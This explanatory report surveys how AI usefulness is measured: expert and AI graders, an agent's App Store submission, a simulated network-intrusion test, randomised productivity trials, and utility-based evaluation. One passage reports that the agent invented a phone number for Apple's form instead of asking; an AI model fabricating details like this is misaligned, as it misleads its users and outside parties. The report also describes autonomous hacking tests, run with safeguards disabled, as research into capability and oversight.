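An automation rate of 15.8% may not save a client money. The average project had cost about $633. If Fable 5 succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, trying it first would save money only if the attempt and checking the result together cost less than about $100. A client who knew which projects suited the model could do much better by giving it only those.

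### Replacing the human judges

Human judging is expensive, so both teams also tried automatic graders. GDPval's grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the professionals agreed with each other. The Remote Labor Index shows how automatic grading can go wrong when the models change. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until it gave a group of earlier models about the same average automation rate as people did, then applied it to two newer models.

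| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but its percentages were two to three times too high. Judging a 3D design properly requires opening the file in the right program and inspecting it, which AI agents still do badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it built was crude.

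The most recent GDPval results, from Artificial Analysis' version of the test, GDPval-AA, have the same weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly led that version in late November 2026. A panel of AI judges compares the models' answers, and the scale is anchored to another model instead of to human work, so the ratings don't measure how often a model matches a professional.

The amount of work a model does on each task can also affect its rating. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45. Astra's lower rating may mean that it stopped too early, not that it was less able.

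Even with perfect judges, neither test would measure a whole job. The model receives one complete set of instructions and delivers one result, while an employee often has to find out what the client wants, ask questions and respond to changes. GPT models did worse on GDPval when the team gave them less context. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on such tests to mean that people will delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, much as programmers already do, not that models can take over entire professions.

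### Open-world evaluation

To include the parts of a job that these tests leave out, an evaluator can let an agent loose on one long task in the real world and study closely what it does. Kapoor and colleagues call this open-world evaluation and describe it along five dimensions:

- **Openness:** the agent deals with real users, services or platforms instead of a simulation.
- **Complexity and duration:** the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on each other.
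- **Number of tasks:** there are few enough for people to examine each one in detail.
- **Human intervention:** people may remove obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability being tested.
- **Method of evaluation:** people study the record of the agent's actions instead of relying on an average score.

An evaluation doesn't need all five. Anthropic's agents worked in a closed environment when they built a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues still count this because it was a single long project with human intervention and close study of the result. They consider GDPval a borderline case when experts judge it, but much more like an ordinary benchmark when AI does.

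For their own first trial, the team asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They chose an easy app because they were mainly interested in the paperwork, which included certificates, a privacy policy, screenshots and Apple's forms. They spent about eight hours on the setup and did two dry runs without submitting anything to Apple.

The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Development and submission accounted for $25, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through the wait, the agent found a cheaper way to check without prompting, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

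People intervened five times. Four interventions were unavoidable because Apple's rules required a person or the scaffold had crashed. The fifth was avoidable because the agent already had the login details but had forgotten where to find them.

The agent's log also showed that it had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions encouraged this, because they had told the agent they would count avoidable requests for help. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had obvious formatting errors. Apple's approval was therefore evidence that the agent could get through the process, but only weak evidence that it had made a good app.

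One success shows that an agent can complete a task, but not how reliably. An agent that succeeds only once in 20 attempts could still pass a single trial. The trial also didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections.

One success can be enough for an early warning, however. If an agent can publish an app for $25, the App Store may soon have to deal with large numbers of automated submissions, even if many fail. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it.

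A single failure is just as hard to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators state in advance which ability they are testing, record each intervention and publish the logs and costs. They also suggest using a second agent to monitor the first in real time, which might have caught the invented phone number before it reached Apple.

### A hard network test that models soon solved

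Realistic tests can saturate too. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. Its two earlier networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to part of the system. The institute reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of them in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

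The institute then built a harder network called Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that security specialists reviewed the network's design and that nobody deliberately left a way in. A success is therefore more convincing than one on a test with a planted weakness, but a failure is harder to interpret because the evaluators can't be sure in advance that the task is possible.

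Only months after models first completed the older networks, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The result is therefore much better evidence of reliability than one published app, but only of reliability under the test's conditions.

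A mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, and repeating the test 12 times can't show how the model would have done without it. No security team was watching the network or trying to stop the attack. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit the model's use for hacking. The test therefore doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

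Zero Energy is still a useful warning about what attackers might soon be able to do. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. But the test can now do little to distinguish the strongest models except by speed and cost. Correcting the setup error and adding human defenders would make it harder and more realistic.

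## Measuring what happens when people use the system

In tests such as GDPval, a model receives complete instructions and professionals judge its output. In ordinary use, a person decides what to tell the model, reads the answer and uses it, so even a very good model may not improve the person's results.

### How a good model's help gets lost

Suppose a model names the right illness in 95% of cases, given a full description of the symptoms. If users mention the decisive symptom 70% of the time, and recognise the right answer 60% of the time when they get it, the model's help leads to the right conclusion in only about 40% of cases (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6). A medical benchmark measures only the first number, because its questions already contain the relevant facts and a grader reads the answers.

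Checking also takes time. As with the surveyors' reports, trying the model first is worthwhile only if its work is usable often enough to make up for the time spent prompting, waiting and reviewing.

Even a large saving may affect only one part of a job. If writing code takes up a share c of the working time, and AI makes that part s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

times as fast. When coding is 40% of the job and becomes five times as fast, the job becomes 1.47 times as fast. With instant coding, the figure would still be only 1.67. Kwa, who led METR's time-horizon study, reasons similarly about AI companies. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise a company's total output of code only up to a fixed limit. He presents this model as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

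### What random assignment adds

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be misleading. Keen programmers may adopt it first, and people may save it for the tasks where it helps most. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or which tasks it may be used on. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so a difference in outcomes too large to be due to chance must come from access to AI.

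Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, ran such a trial by giving 96 Google engineers the same complex task. Three AI features cut the time they spent on it by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. A single assigned task doesn't show how AI affects people's speed on their own projects, in code they know well.

### The slowdown of early 2025

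METR recruited 16 programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

The programmers listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or prohibit AI. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they had defined the tasks in advance, they couldn't appear more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

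The trial measured

(average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

AI increased the time the programmers took by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder, according to the forecasts made before the coin flip. The 19% figure adjusts for this. The times were self-reported too, but logging time spent on a task is easier than judging how long the same task would have taken without AI.

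Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more prompting, waiting, reviewing and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the programmers' familiarity with their projects and the size of those projects, but the trial was too small to establish how much each one mattered.

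Even the models of the time could do more than the slowdown suggests. In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right without human help, but left out documentation or tests, or broke style rules. METR (2025) worried that people would read the trial as evidence that AI tools were not capable or useful in general.

### Why the follow-up was hard to read

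METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who returned from the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new ones, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

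METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Selection like this hides the largest gains. Suppose AI saves 80% of the time on 30 of a programmer's 100 equally long tasks and saves no time on the others. The true saving is 24%. If the programmer keeps half of those 30 tasks out of the trial, even a perfectly run trial of the remaining 85 will measure a saving of only 14%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that enter the trial.

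The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One participant finished none of the tasks they were supposed to do without AI. Some people also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

METR believes that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates are probably too low. The change among the returning programmers was in the same direction. If the two trials' estimates are treated as independent, they differ by a little over two standard errors. But a different mix of tasks could explain part of the difference, so the size of the improvement remains unknown.

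METR is considering several new designs. More people might agree to work without AI if trials were shorter and paid more. Assigning fixed tasks would stop participants from choosing what to submit, but those tasks would be less realistic than their own work. Randomising people instead of tasks would also reduce participants' selection of tasks, but AI enthusiasts would be even less likely to join if they might have to give up AI for the entire trial.

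### Medical advice in the hands of the public

A medical trial shows more directly how performance drops when people use a model, because it also tested the models alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The trial randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home.

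| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. In the conversations, users often left out important details, and models sometimes misinterpreted the information they received. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, users didn't always include it in their final answers.

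The gap was about 60 points for naming a condition but only about 12 for choosing what to do, which is the decision that matters most to a patient. Much of the problem with that decision was therefore that the models themselves were often wrong. Medical exam questions and conversations with simulated patients did not predict the failures with real people.

The participants acted out a written case, and someone with real chest pain may describe it differently. The models also date from 2024, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing details. *More than Decision Support* (2026) came closer to everyday use by following 25 people with active health concerns for four weeks, but it had no control group, so it can't show whether the chatbots improved their health decisions.

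### A company that set out to double its output

Trials are short, but a company may take months to change how it works. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 programmers there and 196,212 pull requests. The monthly average per active programmer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

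AI use was not randomly assigned, and the early adopters had been unusually productive before they started. The researchers therefore compared each programmer's change in output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. For example, if an adopter goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the adopter's output grows by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so adoption accounts for a factor of 1.25 (1.5 / 1.2).

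By this method, programmers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and 46% more at the level of use they had reached by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected everyone at once. Some of those changes may also have come from AI, so its total effect lies between a factor of 1.5 and 2.1. Two stricter statistical methods gave smaller and less certain estimates, partly because they attribute more of the shared rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI use.

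The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that people weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a numerical target. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in output. Heavy users of AI roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, but the total grew so much that reversals per programmer still increased by a factor of about 1.4. The count also misses faults that nobody has noticed, and people were looking less closely. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, so a pull request merged in 2026 had passed a different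 check from one merged in 2024. This matters because human maintainers reject many AI patches that pass automatic tests.

He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it put no limit on spending on AI tools and much of its code was new. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

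### From written code to software people use

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, from writing lines of code to releasing finished versions. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

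The study covered autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows average activity after people had adopted all three, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

| Activity | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
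| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. These are averages of each person's percentage change, so they don't show how much total output grew. If one programmer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. The gains were larger for less active programmers, so total commits probably grew by less than 180%.

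Demirer and colleagues explain the decline from one stage to the next with a model in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort, such as reviewing code. How well one can replace the other is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which they estimate at 0.25, a low value. In a standard version of such a model, if AI's contribution has weight a and grows by a factor x while human effort stays the same, output grows by

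(a·x^ρ + 1 − a)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

For σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. With equal weights, doubling AI's contribution raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of AI work raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the formula shows how a 17-fold increase in lines of code can lead to so few additional releases.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. The extra apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them, but the data don't show which. The study covers public projects, so it misses software that companies write for themselves. Few people had published any releases before adopting AI, so the figure for releases is based on far fewer people than the figure for commits.

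### Faster research at an AI company

Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR studied whether Anthropic was speeding up its research by using its own models to build the next ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the evidence, which included computing power, staffing, the performance of released and unreleased models, employee surveys and about 15 interviews.

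METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

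This observation has no control group, since nobody could watch the same company do its research without AI. The acceleration is also measured largely on benchmarks, so anything that raises scores without adding ability, such as practice on similar tasks, could inflate it. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than a finding about well-defined tasks. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because that evidence could help competitors.

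Asking employees how much AI helps them has its own problems, as the 2025 trial showed. METR (2026) adds that a gain in speed can exceed the gain in value. An engineer might use AI to build a chart in an hour that would have taken a day by hand, but if the chart wasn't worth a day's work, the gain in value is much smaller than the gain in speed. METR therefore prefers to ask about value, though it admits that people find value harder to judge.

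### Where people's results follow the benchmarks

The results mostly agree in direction, with better tools bringing larger gains. In the GitHub data, autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. METR's two trials also suggest that a slowdown became a possible speed-up as the tools improved.

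How much AI helps programmers depends on the kind of work, as benchmarks would lead one to expect. Most coding benchmarks use self-contained tasks, and in trials AI has clearly saved time on such tasks. The gains are smallest, or even negative, in old and complicated projects, where much of what a programmer needs to know isn't written down.

The size of the gains does not track benchmark results. METR's time horizon doubled every few months in 2024 and 2025, while the GitHub study found 30% more releases from all the tools combined. These figures measure different things, so they need not grow equally, but a forecast of software output based on the time horizon would have been far off. In the medical trial, the models' high scores at naming conditions were of almost no use in predicting how well people would do using the models.

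The studies disagree about the effect of individual models. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers' gains tracked the release of major new models. At the company that doubled its output, people who used AI did not gain measurably more than their colleagues after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. The second result is weak evidence against the new models because only 36 programmers were still working without AI by the last release, and the comparison cancels out any benefit that reached everyone, such as better automated reviews.

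### The case for measuring utility

Some researchers conclude that evaluators should measure the benefit to people directly. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, published this argument in May 2026, based on 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law. They identify three types of failure:

- **Proxy displacement:** evaluators treat a convenient measure as the thing they care about. Code can pass its tests and still contain security flaws.
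- **Temporal collapse:** evaluators treat success with AI at hand as a lasting gain. Students may finish an exercise faster with a chatbot and remember less of it a month later.
- **Distributional concealment:** a good average hides harm to a particular group.

Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a coding assistant that scores +0.4 for senior engineers and −0.3 for juniors. If 70% of the staff are senior, the average is +0.19, and a manager who saw only that number would give the assistant to everyone.

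They define utility as the change in what a person can achieve because of using AI:

utility = capability after use − capability before use.

Capability here means the person's capability, which includes the quality of their decisions, their memory and their safety. To measure immediate help, an evaluator compares the person's work with AI to what they could do at that time without it. To measure learning, the evaluator compares the person's unaided work before and after weeks of use.

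The second comparison needs a control group. A student's essays usually improve over a year even without AI, so subtracting last year's score from this year's would count ordinary progress as an effect of AI. Separating them requires random assignment, or at least a careful comparison with similar students.

The 28 cases are weaker support for the argument than their number suggests. Several involve older prediction systems rather than generative AI, including a hospital tool that missed 67% of sepsis cases. A list of failures also can't show how often high-scoring systems fail, because it leaves out the successes. The cases do show that each type of failure occurs in practice.

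Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that better benchmarks alone would not solve the problem. They agree that harder and fresher tests are useful, but point out that no single test session can show whether someone's skills fade over six months. They answer the objection about cost by saying that failures in hospitals or courts cost more than studies, and suggest using simulated users to reduce the expense. They concede that simulated users may share the blind spots of the model under test, so they want to calibrate these users against real people first. The medical trial supports that caution, since its simulated patients did not reveal how real ones would fail.

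A more basic difficulty with judging a model by its utility is that utility also depends on the users and their organisation. A small benefit therefore doesn't prove that the model is weak. Everyone at the company with the output target had the same tools, but heavy users gained a lot and light users gained nothing. A hospital might get little from an excellent diagnostic model because its doctors have no time to read the output. If a better booking system gave them that time, the model's utility could rise without any change to the model.

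To find the cause of poor results, an evaluator can test the person alone, the model alone and the two together, as Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend. If the model does well alone but people do poorly with it, the evaluator can give some users a checklist of facts to mention, or have the model ask for them. If results improve, users had been leaving out facts the model needed. If the model also does poorly alone, it may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to elicit it.
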